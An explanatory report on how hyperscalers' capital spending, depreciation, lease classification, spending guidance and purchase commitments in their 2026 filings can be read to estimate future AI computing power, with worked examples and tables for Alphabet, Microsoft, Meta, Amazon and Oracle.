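# What hyperscaler capital spending and depreciation choices reveal about future AI compute

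## How data-centre spending is recorded and how it becomes computing power

Hyperscalers are the companies that run data centres on the largest scale. The term usually covers Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta, and often Oracle too. They are the main buyers of accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic in AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The research group Epoch AI estimates that these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They rarely disclose how many chips they buy, but because their shares are publicly traded, they must publish accounts every quarter. Those accounts are some of the best evidence outsiders have about how much computing power will exist in a few years.

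People who forecast AI want that number because developers use computing power ("compute") to run experiments, train models, and run finished models for users (inference). AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI's next few years, counts compute among the key inputs to AI progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calls the scaling of compute the key physical trend behind progress at the frontier. Forecasters who attribute most progress to better algorithms still need to know how much hardware those algorithms will run on.

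The companies that buy the chips are often not the ones that train the best-known models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI labs mostly use chips that their parent companies own, but the parents also use their chips for other purposes. Google rents some to cloud customers, and both companies use some to run large models that choose which adverts and posts people see.

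### From order to running chip

A company's accounts have three main statements. The income statement subtracts expenses from revenue over a period to give profit. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on a single day. The cash flow statement tracks the money that came in and went out. Spending on a chip that goes into use appears in all three at different times, usually after first appearing in a footnote. The table traces this spending with figures from Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator for the period to 30 June 2026.

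| Step | Where it appears | Alphabet, mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order | Purchase commitment, in a note to the accounts | $707.0 billion outstanding |
| Prepayment, if any | Cash goes out; a deposit appears on the balance sheet | – |
| Delivery | Property and equipment on the balance sheet, with a debt to the supplier until the company pays | $29.1 billion still unpaid |
| Payment | Capital spending ("capex"), in the cash flow statement | $80.6 billion in six months |
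| Installation and connection to power | "Assets not yet in service", on the balance sheet | $122.8 billion |
| Use | Depreciation charge, in the income statement | $13.6 billion in six months |

An order stays out of the three statements until one side delivers something, so the commitment figure covers spending furthest in the future. It is almost nine times what Alphabet paid for property and equipment in the half-year, and the company expects the supply contracts behind most of it to run through 2030. The figure is an imperfect measure of orders for chips that Alphabet will operate, because it excludes contracts with a year or less remaining and includes content licences, as well as energy contracts that last up to 26 years. Some of it also pays for components of products that Alphabet sells, which now include whole TPU systems. Alphabet records those systems as inventory, not capital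 spending. Inventory, which also includes Pixel phones, rose from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion in six months.

A quarter's capital spending is a slightly imprecise record of the equipment that arrived in that quarter, because companies may pay suppliers before the chips are made or after they are delivered. Companies can also acquire equipment without recording any capital spending. When Alphabet bought Intersect, an energy developer, in March 2026, it gained $5.1 billion of property and equipment but recorded the cash it paid under acquisitions.

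Servers can appear on the balance sheet as assets before they have a power connection and can compute anything. Assets not yet in service made up 38% of Alphabet's net property and equipment in June 2026, up from 32% six months earlier. That figure combines buildings under construction with servers awaiting installation, so outsiders cannot use it to count idle chips. The wait can be short for servers. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave put the gap between delivery and first revenue at about three months in May 2025, and at weeks by the end of that year. Land, buildings and power take longer. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in 2026 that the company spends cash 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers, depending on the component, and that much of the 2026 capital spending for its cloud division, AWS, would bring in revenue only in 2027 and 2028. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts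 of power capacity in 2025 and still could not meet all the demand it had.

Once the server is running, its cost starts to appear on the income statement, on a line that depends on how the server is used. Machines that serve customers add to the cost of revenue. Microsoft instead records the cost of training AI models and the depreciation of research equipment under research and development expense, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*) for the year to June 2026. That expense came to $35.6 billion, but it also includes salaries and many other costs, so it gives at most a loose ceiling on what Microsoft recorded there for training its own models.

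### Profit, cash and depreciation

Suppose a company buys servers for $600 million. The cash goes out once. The company does not charge the whole $600 million against that year's profit, because the servers will help to earn revenue for years. It picks a useful life, the number of years over which it expects the servers to serve it, and under straight-line depreciation it charges an equal part of the cost each year:

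yearly charge = (cost − expected resale value) ÷ useful life

If a company buys $600 million of servers and expects no resale value, depreciating them over six years reduces profit by $100 million a year, while depreciating them over three reduces it by $200 million a year. The cash paid and the total charge over six years are the same. The shorter life makes profit $100 million a year lower in the first three years and $100 million a year higher in the next three. After three years, a company that assumed a six-year life still shows $300 million of servers on its balance sheet, while a company that assumed three shows none, even though both have the same machines.

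When spending grows fast, depreciation lags far behind it. Alphabet paid $80.6 billion for property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but recorded only $13.6 billion of depreciation, partly because so much of what it had bought was not yet in service. Analysts therefore also look at free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus cash capital spending and does not depend on estimates of useful lives. A company can report a profit while its free cash flow is negative. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that capital spending was $51.4 billion between July and September 2026, more than the company's cash from operations. Profit can also overstate how much cash a company generates. Alphabet's $112.2 billion profit in the previous quarter included $99.0 billion of pre-tax gains on shares it held in other companies, most of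 which were non-cash changes in valuation.

Management estimates an asset's useful life, which Amazon puts at five to six years for chips and servers. Economic depreciation is the actual fall in what an asset can earn or sell for as it ages. It may be faster or slower than the depreciation implied by the useful life, and neither measures how many machines still work. A server can run for years after its book value reaches zero, and a company that scraps one early must write off its remaining book value.

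The useful life a company assumes for its buildings also affects its reported capital spending, through leases. US accounting rules treat a lease much like a purchase, as a "finance lease", if it meets any of several tests, one of which is that it covers most of the asset's remaining life. Otherwise it is an "operating lease", which is treated much like rent. A 15-year lease covers all of a building's life if that life is 15 years, but only 60% if it is 25. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the life it assumes for data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said this would make more of its future data-centre leases operating leases, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. Microsoft counts finance leases as capital spending but not operating leases, according to BTW Media, so its reported capital spending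 will be lower than it would have been for the same buildings.

### Units of computing power

Counting chips is not much use when one model of chip is several times as fast as another. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which takes as its yardstick the Nvidia H100. That chip has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (a low-precision format common in AI), a figure that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses for its conversions:

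H100e = number of chips × (rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of an H100)

A TPUv7, one of Google's recent chips, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so a million equal about 660,000 H100e. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. H100e measures only rated speed. Memory and the links between chips also affect performance, to a degree that depends on the job, so two fleets with the same H100e total may not be equally good at training a large model.

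Installed compute is the total capacity of the AI chips running in data centres at a given time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. The number of operations that chips perform depends on their capacity, how long they run and what fraction of their rated speed they reach. For example, 100,000 H100e running for 100 days at 30% of their rated speed perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

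### From spending to a training run

Anyone who uses hyperscalers' accounts to forecast AI is relying, openly or not, on a chain of inference:

spending → chips bought → chips still running → share used by frontier developers → size of a training run

Each arrow is roughly a multiplication, so errors multiply too. An estimate that is too high by a factor of 1.5 at each of the four steps ends up too high by a factor of about five. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but the errors may all be in the same direction.

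It is hard to estimate chip purchases from capital spending because the companies do not report how much of it goes to AI, let alone to chips, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates points out. Amazon's total includes warehouses. Oracle leases its data centres, so most of its capital spending is on computing equipment, and a dollar of it probably buys more chips than a dollar of Amazon's. S&P Global (2026) puts the split in Alphabet's 2026 plan at about 60% for servers and 40% for data centres and networking. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy, puts the full cost of deploying a rack of 72 GPUs at about $4.5 million, roughly two-thirds of it for the rack itself. The two fractions are not comparable, because the 60% covers every kind of server Alphabet buys and the two-thirds describes a single AI rack.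 The price per chip is also uncertain, since big buyers get discounts and Google and Amazon partly use chips of their own design.

Rented capacity also complicates estimates of total computing power. Alphabet has been renting cloud capacity from other companies because its own data centres can't meet its needs, according to S&P Global. Alphabet records the rent as an operating cost, while the provider records the chips as capital spending. Adding the chips Alphabet uses to the chips the provider owns would count the rented ones twice.

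The number of chips running is uncertain because it depends on when chips enter use and when they leave it. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, and Epoch AI assumes that the chips enter use between half a quarter and two quarters later. Because the fleet is growing fast, this lag greatly affects the count. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter and only about 12 million if it was two, by Epoch AI's estimate. Chips leave use when they fail or their owners retire them. A useful life in the accounts is an assumption about when that will happen, and the actual date may be quite different.

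The share of AI compute that goes to frontier developers depends on decisions inside a few companies. Neither Google nor Meta discloses exactly how it divides its chips between its AI lab and everything else. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms for their own customers. Epoch AI calculates that whether this compute is credited to the developer can change the estimates by around 10–25%. Its best guess is that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

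The size of a training run depends on how a developer divides its compute as well as on how much it has. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer can therefore train a much bigger model without adding chips, by giving the run a larger share of the compute it already rents. It can also triple its fleet of chips, use the added compute to serve customers, and keep its training runs the same size.

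## What companies report as capital spending, and how well their guidance predicts it

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta recorded just over $210 billion of capital spending between July and September 2026. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). It was also 84% of their total for all of 2024. The table shows each company's spending for the quarter beside its latest guidance, which is its public forecast of spending for the calendar year.

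| Company | Spending, July–September 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Guidance for 2026, as of October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +30% | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | +84% | $720–740 billion |

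These figures agree with the companies' own documents where the two overlap. Alphabet reported spending $80.6 billion in the first half of 2026 in its quarterly report, and adding the third quarter gives Fitzgerald's year-to-date figure of $132 billion. The July guidance he lists matches Meta's second-quarter results (Meta, 2026) and Microsoft's July earnings call (Microsoft, 2026). For Amazon's quarter, Fitzgerald gives $78.7 billion, including finance leases, while 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives $75.9 billion.

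The four companies had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance leaves $205–225 billion for the last quarter, about what they spent in the third. But the split between them looks odd, because Alphabet needs to spend another $63–73 billion to reach its guided range and Meta another $49–59 billion, both far above their previous quarterly highs. That leaves roughly $90 billion for Amazon and Microsoft, which together spent $124 billion in the third quarter. Amazon's guidance excludes finance leases, but they account for only a few billion dollars of the difference. Either the two companies' combined spending is about to fall by about 25%, or at least one of them will exceed its guidance.

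The companies have not yet given figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly", and Microsoft expects its spending to grow faster in the first half of 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a combined $1 trillion that year. That would be 35–39% above this year's guidance, a sharp slowdown in growth, since this year's guidance is 73–78% above the $416 billion they spent in 2025.

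### Four companies, several definitions

The companies define capital spending differently when they talk to investors, so adding their figures together mixes different measures. Epoch AI has set out the differences. Alphabet and Oracle count only the cash they pay for property and equipment. Meta adds the principal it repays on its finance leases. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease when the lease starts, as well as equipment it has received but not yet paid for.

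Suppose that in one year a company pays $1 billion in cash for servers, receives another $200 million of servers on credit, starts a finance lease on a $1 billion data centre, and repays $50 million of the lease principal. It would report capital spending of $1 billion by Alphabet's method, $1.05 billion by Meta's, and $2.2 billion by Microsoft's.

Differences in definition lead to large differences in the reported figures. Microsoft reported $34.9 billion of capital spending for July to September 2025 (Platformonomics, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2025). That included $19.4 billion in cash payments, $11.1 billion in finance leases, and about $4.4 billion of equipment received but not yet paid for. Alphabet's method, which counts only cash payments, would have given a figure 44% lower. For April to June 2026, Microsoft reported $41 billion, of which it paid $35.8 billion in cash. Its growth between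 those two quarters was therefore 17% on its own definition and 85% on Alphabet's.

Most of that gap comes from leases, but the timing of payments also contributes. When Alphabet raised its 2025 guidance that October, it warned that the timing of cash payments could change the reported figure. Amazon ended 2025 with more than $10 billion of infrastructure that it had acquired but not yet paid for, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Under a cash definition, that infrastructure counts as 2026 capital spending, although some of it may already have been running in 2025.

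Some data centres never appear in the capital spending of the company that uses them. Meta put its Louisiana site into a joint venture in which it owns 20%. Its finance chief said in October 2025 that Meta would no longer record the construction cost as capital spending, and would record its 20% contribution under other investing cash flows. A second project, in Texas, now has a similar structure, and the two are together expected to cost $41 billion. Meta will lease both sites once they are ready, so it will have the same use of their computing power as if it had built them itself.

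### A consistent series

Epoch AI avoids the companies' own totals by going to their filings with the US securities regulator, where standard electronic tags label each figure. For Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle it adds two items each quarter:

standardised capital spending = cash paid for property and equipment + assets obtained under new finance leases

The cash figure is available for every company and quarter. The lease figure is harder to obtain because Meta and Oracle do not use the exact tag. Epoch AI infers Meta's new leases from changes in the total value of its leased assets, and reconstructs Oracle's from the value of its leased assets and their amortisation. It calls this an imperfect approximation that may understate the true amount. Epoch AI also aligns the companies' reporting periods, since Oracle's financial year ends in May, and calculates each company's fourth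 quarter by subtracting the first three quarters from the annual total.

Epoch AI then fits an exponential curve to the quarters from April 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, to the end of 2025. The curve rises by 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. The interval reflects how closely past spending followed a smooth curve and doesn't account for the chance that the trend will break.

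Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extends the curve to $770 billion for the five companies in 2026. At the time, company statements and analysts' projections pointed to slower growth, but guidance has since risen to a similar level. In July, FactSet (2026), a financial data company, put the five companies' combined guidance for calendar 2026 at close to $800 billion, including finance leases and customers' prepayments. The same article gives a second total of just over $690 billion, which covers only cash spending and follows each company's own financial year. Using one measure for 2025 and the other for 2026 could therefore throw off a comparison by more than $100 billion.

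The best measure of capital spending depends on the question. Epoch AI excludes finance leases when it compares spending with the cash the companies generate, because it is comparing cash flows rather than measuring added capacity. The broader measure, which includes finance leases, is better for forecasting computing power, but it still understates how much capacity the companies are adding because it omits operating leases.

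### What the money buys

Even a consistently defined total includes much besides AI chips. Amazon's includes warehouses, robots and satellites. The company reports spending by its cloud division, AWS, separately. In 2025, AWS accounted for $96.5 billion of the $134.7 billion total, or 72%. Platformonomics calls attributing the whole total to AWS the most common error in discussions of Amazon's spending, since it counts almost $40 billion of other spending as spending on data centres.

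The annual share is also safer to use than a quarterly one. AWS accounted for less than half of Amazon's spending in the second quarter of 2025 and 78.5% in the third. Fitzgerald puts AWS's share for the third quarter of 2026 at over 73%, but his dollar figures ($51.1 billion out of $78.7 billion) imply 65%, a difference of more than $6 billion.

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend overwhelmingly on data centres, so for them the more useful division is between the buildings and the machines inside. Alphabet said that about 60% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025 went on servers, and a year later it gave a figure of about 65%. The two figures aren't comparable, because Alphabet grouped networking equipment with data centres in 2025 and with servers in 2026. The share going to servers alone may have risen, stayed the same or fallen.

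Microsoft divides its capital spending by how long the assets last. Short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and ordinary processors (CPUs), made up roughly half of its spending in the third quarter of 2025 and roughly two-thirds in the second quarter of 2026. FactSet describes a similar shift across the five companies, with processors and servers rising from about 43% of capital spending in 2022 to about 60% in 2026. If the companies are now filling buildings they started earlier, a dollar of capital spending buys more computing equipment than it did, at constant prices. Not all spending on short-lived assets is for AI, however. Microsoft attributed part of it to customers' demand for non-AI computing, and in earlier quarters it also cited replacing worn-out servers.

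A balance sheet can help here, because it lists what a company has acquired by type. Epoch AI used Microsoft's to examine the second half of 2025. It chose Microsoft partly because only Microsoft and Meta publish the breakdown every quarter. The analysis rests on an identity for gross property and equipment, which is everything the company holds, valued at its original purchase price:

closing balance = opening balance + additions − retirements

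Microsoft's balance grew by $68 billion in those six months, nearly as much as in all of the previous year. Servers, networking equipment and internal software made up 57% of the growth, and buildings made up 39%.

The $68 billion is the growth in Microsoft's assets after retirements of old equipment. Capital spending in the period was about $65 billion on Epoch AI's standardised measure. Microsoft also received about $16 billion more equipment than it paid for, which brings additions to roughly $81 billion, and it retired about $13 billion of old equipment. Asset growth was close to capital spending only because the $16 billion and $13 billion adjustments nearly cancelled.

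The 57% is also net of retirements, which are mostly servers and networking gear, so it understates how much of the new spending went on computing. The filings don't break down retirements by type, but if all $13 billion came from IT equipment, that category would account for about 64% of additions, which is a rough upper limit. Computing equipment therefore made up somewhere between 57% and 64% of what Microsoft acquired, unless it retired buildings on an unusual scale. Filings don't show how many of the servers held AI chips.

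### How Microsoft's forecast fell by $15 billion without a change of plan

In April 2026 Microsoft said it expected to invest about $190 billion in the calendar year, and in July it lowered the figure to about $175 billion. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that the company's investment expectations had not changed and that the whole reduction came from the longer life it now assumes for buildings.

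A lease counts as a finance lease if it covers the "major part" of the building's remaining life. The US accounting standard does not fix a percentage, but it accepts 75% as a reasonable line, and companies customarily use it:

lease term ÷ remaining life of the building ≥ 75% → finance lease

A 15-year lease on a new data centre has therefore gone from covering 100% of the building's assumed life to 60%, which is too short to count as a finance lease under this test. The shortest lease on a new building that meets the test has gone from a little over 11 years to almost 19. Leases between those lengths now become operating leases unless they meet another test, for example because the payments add up to substantially all of the building's value.

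For a lease worth $1 billion, Microsoft would previously have recorded $1 billion of capital spending, the figure most people quote, when the lease began. Now it records none and charges the rent to its costs over the term of the lease. The lease still appears on the balance sheet, because US rules require an asset and a liability for an operating lease.

The change covered only half the year but had a large effect on that number. Microsoft recorded $29 billion of finance leases in 2025, so $15 billion is about six months' worth at that pace. Compared with the $118 billion Microsoft spent in 2025, the April forecast implied growth of 61% and the July forecast 48%. Anyone comparing the two forecasts without reading Hood's explanation would have concluded that Microsoft was slowing down.

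Epoch AI's series has the same problem because it includes new finance leases but excludes operating ones, so Microsoft's reclassified buildings will drop out of it too. Standard tags make companies comparable only if they classify their leases in similar ways. Morningstar analyst Dan Romanoff told clients that he did not consider the change controversial (CFO Dive, 2026), and the new estimate of how long a building lasts is reasonable enough. Forecasters can correct for the reclassification by adding the $15 billion back.

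Microsoft cut its forecast again in October, to $170 billion, this time because some contracts for GPU capacity from outside suppliers slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that spending for the quarter was $45.2 billion, against a forecast of more than $50 billion. The cut suggests that Microsoft treats at least some of these contracts as finance leases, since ordinary rent for cloud capacity would not have been in the forecast.

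Suppliers were also running late elsewhere. IREN, which rents out AI computing, moved its target of $4 billion in annualised revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). The October cut was a third of the size of the July one, but only the October cut is useful for forecasting computing power, because it reflects some of Microsoft's capacity arriving a few months late. On the definition Microsoft used until June, its forecast would now be about $185 billion, and the total for the four companies would be about $735–755 billion.

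### Guidance as a forecast

A company's guidance is the most direct evidence about its spending over the next year, so its past accuracy matters. Only Meta published a dollar range ahead of both 2023 and 2024. The others mostly described their plans for those years in words, or gave a figure once the year was well under way. For 2025, the table also covers Amazon and Alphabet. Amazon's first figure is an annual rate based on a quarter that the company called representative. The last two columns compare actual spending with the midpoint of the guidance, so a plus sign means that the company spent more than the midpoint.

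| Year | Company | First guidance | Last guidance | Outcome | Against first | Against last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Meta | $34–39 billion | $27–29 billion | $28.1 billion | −23% | 0% |
| 2024 | Meta | $30–35 billion | $38–40 billion | $39.2 billion | +21% | +1% |
| 2025 | Meta | $60–65 billion | $70–72 billion | $72.2 billion | +16% | +2% |
| 2025 | Alphabet | $75 billion | $91–93 billion | $91.5 billion | +22% | −1% |
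| 2025 | Amazon | about $105 billion | $125 billion | $128 billion | +22% | +2% |

Companies' last guidance of the year has been accurate to within about 2%, but they give it in late October, when most of the money is already spent. In October 2025, Amazon was still raising its guidance, from $118 billion to $125 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings* (2025). It then spent $128 billion, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). Fitzgerald's figure for 2025 is $134.7 billion because it includes finance leases, and using it here would triple the apparent error.

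The first guidance of the year has been a much worse predictor. In 2024 and 2025 it was too low every time, by 16–22%. But Meta cut its plans during 2023, and its first guidance for that year was too high by a similar margin.

The year 2026 has so far followed the pattern of 2024 and 2025, with smaller revisions.

| Company | January–February | April | July | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
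| Amazon | $200 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $125–145 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | none | $190 billion | $175 billion (new lease classification) | $170 billion |

The midpoints of Amazon's, Alphabet's and Meta's guidance have risen by 10–12% since the start of the year. Microsoft's has fallen by about 3% since April, after adding back the lease change. October's guidance may be less reliable than last year's because meeting it requires a larger increase in fourth-quarter spending. Alphabet's October 2025 guidance required spending to rise by 14–23% from the third quarter to the fourth, and this year's requires a rise of 23–42%.

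Higher component prices can raise a company's guidance, or push its spending above forecast, even if it installs only the equipment it planned. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed all of the company's $20 billion increase in July to the cost of memory, according to Fortune (2026). *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its original $190 billion to higher component prices.

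Microsoft's forecasts for single quarters have been both too low and too high. It predicted over $30 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and spent $34.9 billion. It predicted over $40 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and spent $41 billion, then spent about $5 billion less than its next forecast. Its longer-range forecasts have been less consistent. In July 2025 it expected spending to grow more slowly in its 2026 financial year than the 58% of the year before, but three months later it expected faster growth.

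Financial analysts have been less accurate than the companies at predicting spending a year ahead. IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026) reported that at the start of February, just before Alphabet gave its first guidance for 2026, analysts' average forecast for the year was $115.3 billion according to the data company LSEG, or $119.5 billion according to Bloomberg. Alphabet's guidance was around $180 billion. If the company spends even the minimum in its current range, it will exceed those forecasts by 63–69%. For the quarter that had just ended, the analysts' forecast of $28.2 billion was only about 1% above the $27.9 billion Alphabet reported.

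The most likely explanation is that analysts get most of their information about next year from the companies. FactSet notes that analysts' estimates are close to guidance and that analysts have repeatedly raised them as guidance rose. Consensus is therefore not independent of guidance once the companies have issued it, and before then it may be little more than an extrapolation. FactSet's July article puts the five companies' cash spending at just over $900 billion in the 2028 financial year. The companies' later statements about 2027 suggest that they could pass that figure a year early.

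There are reasons to think companies guess low during a boom, which would give some support to turning this record into a rule, such as adding 15% to whatever a company first announces. Meta said in October 2025 that its computing needs had grown even compared with its own expectations three months before. Announcing a large number can also hurt a company's share price. Alphabet's shares fell by about 7% after it raised its guidance in July 2026, although they had risen by about as much after it raised it in April.

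But there is little evidence for such a rule. The table has only five entries, from three companies. The four positive errors are closer to one observation than to four, because they all came from the same surge in AI demand, which surprised everybody at once. The fifth error, from the one year in which a company changed its mind about spending, was just as large in the opposite direction.

Companies can also spend less than their guidance. When an analyst asked Hood in July 2026 how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt, she answered that the largest part of its spending now goes on processors with fairly short lead times. If demand changed, she said, the company could slow those purchases and delay work on many of its buildings. The shift towards short-lived assets means that each dollar of guidance buys more chips if companies carry out their plans, but it also makes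 those plans easier to abandon.

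## Purchase commitments, leases and borrowing

Hyperscalers give dollar guidance only for the current year. Evidence about later years comes mostly from the notes to their accounts, which list what they have already agreed to buy and rent. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Together these are more than five times what it plans to spend on property and equipment this year.

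Commitments to future spending have been growing much faster than capital spending. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by nearly $500 billion to $811 billion in the three months to June, according to 华尔街见闻's *谷歌未来支出承诺飙升至8110亿美元*. Meta's purchase commitments and leases not yet begun rose from $421 billion at the end of March to $810 billion at the end of September, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026).

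The table gives the position at the end of September, except for Microsoft, whose lease figure is from June.

| Company | Purchase commitments | Part due soonest | Leases not yet begun | When the leases begin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | $924.4 billion | $213.4 billion within 12 months | $130.5 billion | 2026–2031 |
| Meta | $454.5 billion | $167.3 billion by the end of 2027 | $355.7 billion | 2026–2036 |
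| Amazon | $159.6 billion (property and equipment only) | $77.9 billion by the end of 2027 | $164.9 billion | – |
| Microsoft | no total | – | $329.1 billion | July 2026–June 2033 |

### What the companies have agreed to buy

In *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, Sean (2026) compares the September filings and warns against adding up the purchase totals, because the companies count differently. When a contract's price or volume can vary, Alphabet counts the maximum, while Amazon and Meta count the minimum. A contract to buy between one and two million chips at $5,000 each would add $10 billion to Alphabet's total but only $5 billion to Amazon's. Alphabet also includes about $122 billion that is mostly open purchase orders, while Amazon leaves out its ordinary open orders because it can generally cancel them.

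Most of Alphabet's $924 billion in commitments is for long-term agreements that reserve suppliers' production capacity, both for its own data centres and for products it sells. It expects to make the large majority of those payments by the end of 2031. Spread evenly until then, the total would come to about $176 billion a year, less than the $195–205 billion of capital spending it expects in 2026. Alphabet has therefore reserved the right to keep buying at roughly its present rate for five years, but the total doesn't by itself imply that its spending will keep rising.

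The payment dates support this reading. Nearly all of the $113 billion growth in Alphabet's total between June and September was for later years. The part due soonest grew by only about $13 billion, from $200.7 billion to $213.4 billion.

Energy contracts are among the hardest commitments to leave. Alphabet's run for up to 26 years and generally require it to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less, with substantial fees for ending a contract early. They are good evidence that Alphabet expects to run large data centres for decades, but they help very little in estimating how many chips it will have in 2028.

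Meta has $454.5 billion in contracts that it can't cancel. They cover servers and network equipment, computing capacity rented from other cloud companies, energy for data centres, and hardware for Reality Labs, its headset and smart-glasses division. Meta has also promised to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud services over five years if the provider can't sell the capacity to other customers. The companies that rent capacity to Meta may also include the servers that supply it in their own purchase commitments.

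According to 金融界, Meta had $121.4 billion of payments due in 2027 at the end of September, up from $81.7 billion three months earlier. The total rose by almost half in one quarter, with 2027 only three months away. Companies evidently sign many of their contracts for a given year shortly before it starts, so a low figure for 2028 today is weak evidence that spending in 2028 will be low.

Amazon's figures need the same caution. It has contracts for $63.9 billion of property and equipment in 2027 and $25.2 billion in 2028. It expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than this year's $220 billion, so the 2027 contracts cover less than 30% of that year's planned spending. The low share may only mean that Amazon has kept more of its orders cancellable, or that its contracts have low minimums. Another $94.8 billion of commitments covers energy, digital content and software.

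Microsoft's quarterly report for September has no total for purchase commitments, so outsiders have no equivalent figure for the third-largest spender of the four. As Sean notes, Microsoft does warn investors in the report that it may be able to get scarce supplies only by making long-term commitments.

### Leases that have not begun

A company can sign a lease years before the building is ready. Until the lease begins, it appears only in a note to the accounts, as the sum of all the rent due over its term. BTW Media stresses that this sum is not discounted for payments far in the future. A 20-year lease at $500 million a year adds $10 billion to the note, although only $1 billion falls due in the first two years. At a discount rate of 6%, the 20 years of rent are worth about $5.7 billion today.

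A dollar of these leases therefore represents much less capacity in the next few years than a dollar of server orders. Also, most of the leases are for data centres, which the tenant usually still has to fill with servers. Exceptions include some of Microsoft's contracts for GPU capacity, which it appears to treat as leases.

Microsoft's $329.1 billion of leases that have not yet begun run for between 1 and 20 years. The total rose by $236 billion from $92.7 billion a year earlier, but this increase differs from the amount Microsoft signed during the year because leases leave the total when they begin. BTW Media notes that some of the leases still depend on conditions in the contracts. Microsoft doesn't disclose how many, how much of the total begins in each year, or how much power the sites will have. The total is a more consistent measure than Microsoft's capital spending, because the company's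 decision to reclassify future leases affects how it records them only once they begin.

Meta's total has grown even faster. It was $58.1 billion in September 2025, according to the data site opencapital.sh, and has risen sixfold in a year to $355.7 billion. Some of the leases last 30 years, and some don't begin until 2036. But Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* reports that Meta also signed about $68 billion of data-centre leases in July 2026 that it expects to begin in 2027 and 2028. That $68 billion is more useful than the total for forecasting computing power in those two years.

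Oracle depends on leases more than the others because it rents its data centres instead of building them. At the end of November 2025, it had $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity. The leases had terms of 15 to 19 years, and Oracle expected them to begin by its financial year ending in May 2028. That is an earlier and narrower window than Microsoft's or Meta's.

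### Data centres that belong to joint ventures

Meta has committed to pay 20% of the cost of its joint ventures in Louisiana and Texas, or about $8 billion. Fitzgerald reports that the company will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

When Meta announced the Louisiana venture in October 2025, it said funds run by Blue Owl, an investment firm, would own the other 80%. The venture raised part of its money by selling debt to Pimco and other bond investors. Meta's initial lease lasts only four years, with options to extend. To reassure the investors, Meta guaranteed part of the site's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the site is then worth too little, it may have to pay the venture up to a fixed limit.

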